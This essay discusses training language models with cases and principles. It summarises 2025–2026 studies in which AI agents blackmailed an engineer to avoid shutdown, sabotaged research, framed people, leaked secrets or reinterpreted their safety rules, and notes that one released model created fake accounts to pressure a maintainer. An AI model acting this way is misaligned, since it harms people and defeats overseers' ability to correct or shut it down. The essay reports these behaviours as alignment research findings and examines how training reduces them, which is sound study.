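The method covers only the considerations that experts think of. GPT-4 could vary the players' ages from three to ninety, but the procedure would not prompt it to add a consideration that none of the twenty lawyers had mentioned.

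### Cases and principles correcting each other

Caputo, a legal researcher who has since begun working with the same group, makes a similar criticism in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). He adds that relying on experts at this stage excludes everyone else's views, and he proposes combining cases with principles, as courts do.

He argues that a developer who trains a model to be "fair" leaves the meaning of the word to whatever the model absorbed from its training text. Decided cases make the meaning more definite, but they aren't enough on their own, because a model, like the casuists Arras criticised, also needs some principle to pick out the similarities that matter.

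In law, earlier cases can correct reasoning from a general principle. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Caputo follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks Justice Holmes went wrong by reasoning from a very general idea of public welfare without testing it against the narrower principles behind earlier cases. A legislature can also correct reasoning from cases, by passing a law to stop judges when it thinks they have extended a precedent too far.

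Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles, a language model write cases that test them, and people decide the cases. Their decisions would become fixed points for training. Where people who chose different principles gave the same answer, developers could rely on it without settling the dispute over principles, much as the National Commission did.

This proposal is sensible and doesn't treat principlism and casuistry as rivals, but the original difficulty remains. Caputo accepts that nobody can yet specify which similarities a model should treat as important. He says that the researchers developing the case-based approach had not yet used it to train a model, and that only experiments will show which combination works.

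### Right answers with and without reasons

Anthropic's experiments on training models not to behave harmfully bear on this question. In 2025 it reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. Their three tests measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance. Most of the experiments in this part of the study used Claude Sonnet 4. Its original training text predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have read about the test.

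The researchers began with cases very similar to the tests. Each gave an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 examples in which the agent didn't act unethically and trained the model on those. The rate of harmful choices fell only from 22 to 15 percent, which is surprisingly little given that every example showed the right action in nearly the same situation.

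Next they changed the answers. They instructed the model writing them to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, then deleted those instructions before training. The agents in the answers still did the right thing, but they now tended to explain why. In one example, the agent's managers are judging it by an unfair measure, and it has a chance to alter the figures. It recognises that this would be falsification and decides to object to the measure openly. In an example from the first set, the agent simply assesses a fishing boat's damaged propeller. Training on the answers with reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

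In the third set of cases, which was less similar to the tests, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer. The answers followed Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave and why. This set was far smaller but worked at least as well. The table gives sizes in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

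| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Size of the set | Harmful choices in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, right action with ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model had drafted each answer, reread it beside the relevant part of the constitution, and revised it to fit better. Without this revision, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. Revising may have improved the answers in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, but it does show that well-chosen cases help little if the answers are mediocre.

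The most important comparison used a separate automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour than the three tests. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who trains on cases like the test can therefore end up knowing less about the model than before, because the test no longer detects a fault the model still has.

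The audit doesn't quite show that training on reasons carries over to new cases while training on verdicts alone doesn't. One of the models that did poorly had trained on the larger set of test-like cases, and those answers seem to have included ethical reasons too. But those cases all involved one kind of trap for an AI agent, while the advice covered a broad range of human problems. So reasons may not help much unless the cases are varied.

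Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the tests, and Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training that contained no decided cases in the usual sense. They had a model write documents about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behave well and the narrator describes their thoughts. None of the stories was written to resemble the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The 65 percent is for blackmail alone and comes from a different training set-up, so it isn't comparable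 with the 22 percent in the earlier experiments.

The improvement lasted through later training, as it must to be useful in a finished product. In tests on a smaller, Haiku-type model, versions trained on the documents kept their lead after a further stage in which the developers rewarded harmless behaviour.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how reasons change what a model learns from cases. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents explaining that the model prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable. They trained a second copy on documents explaining that it prefers the same cheeses because they are American. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the model prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. On other subjects, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport,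 and the second took more pro-American political positions.

This result clearly demonstrates the gap in the four-step argument about Tom's rifle. The decided cases were the same for every copy, but each copy extended them in a different direction because it had learned a different account of which features explained them. From the cases alone, neither a model nor a person could tell which extension was correct, or whether the preference extended beyond cheese.

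Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and has an opportunity to leak secrets or put an employee in danger. Two Alibaba models did such things 68 and 54 percent of the time. After reading documents that explained the principles and then training on short conversations that followed those principles, they did so 5 and 7 percent of the time. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written-out reasoning lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 percent.

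That advantage may not last when examples are plentiful. When the number of conversations rose from 1,250 to 80,000, one of the models did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations included reasoning. Both versions scored close to zero on the test, so it could no longer show a difference between them. The documents also covered self-preservation, the subject of the test, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The model had to apply what it learned from short chats to a long task, but its training had already covered the subject.

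The same study compared rules with reasons. All three versions of the guidance contained the same five rules. One added nothing, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke the rules into many detailed sub-rules and was as long as the second. Both additions improved behaviour. They differed more in how well they prevented a fault that Pascal would have recognised, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

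| | Rules alone | Rules with detailed sub-rules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

These results support Caputo's view that principles and examples work better together, and Kutasov and colleagues reached the same conclusion. But the two studies aren't independent, because three researchers worked on both and the tests were similar. A laboratory using other models and tests might get different results.

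### How far does the training carry?

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used to develop them, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So the effects of training against a fault can carry over quite widely. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, which makes them easier to address than faults they can't yet measure.

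Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now spends much of its time investigating things that went wrong, so it probably sees more failures than successes. Still, the team works with Anthropic's newest models, and the update came seven months after colleagues published the more encouraging experiments.

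The two accounts are compatible, because a model can learn not to blackmail anyone and still misbehave in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over further than other training, and they caution that a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. They had applied their methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which later created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Anthropic has also described new simulated settings in which leading models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

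### Why a trained model isn't a casuist

Unlike a casuist, a trained model doesn't have to compare a new case with a settled one. Training adjusts the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and the model doesn't have to consult the examples afterwards. It may have learned a general rule, a habit of cautious phrasing, or a character to imitate.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the last type of explanation. Nearly all of Sonnet 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AI characters behave in the text it learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 did more harm when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the stories worked by changing the character that the model portrays,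 rather than by giving it precedents to reason from.

Models can also respond to features that any casuist would dismiss. In another experiment, the researchers took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of software tools that were no help with the request, and made the background instructions more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the three tests. A person would already know that unused tools have no bearing on whether to help a criminal, just as the price of Tom's rifle has no bearing on whether to return it. Evidence about which cases help a model is therefore a poor guide to which cases would help an ethics committee.

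Researchers also can't rely on asking the model how it decided. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' training examples were explanations addressed to the user, and a model can learn to produce good explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Checking is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Case Law Grounding is easier to inspect, because the model has to mark its precedents and the decision follows from them, but Chen and Zhang tried it only on toxic posts and Reddit comments.

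The dilemmas in these tests were also new only to the model. The researchers could score the answers only because people settled long ago that blackmail is wrong. The closest they could come to testing a dilemma that is new to everyone would be to remove every example of some well-understood feature from a model's training, then present a situation with that feature and see whether the model notices that its cases don't cover it and asks for help. That would be very difficult with a large model, because its original training text mentions almost everything people have written about.
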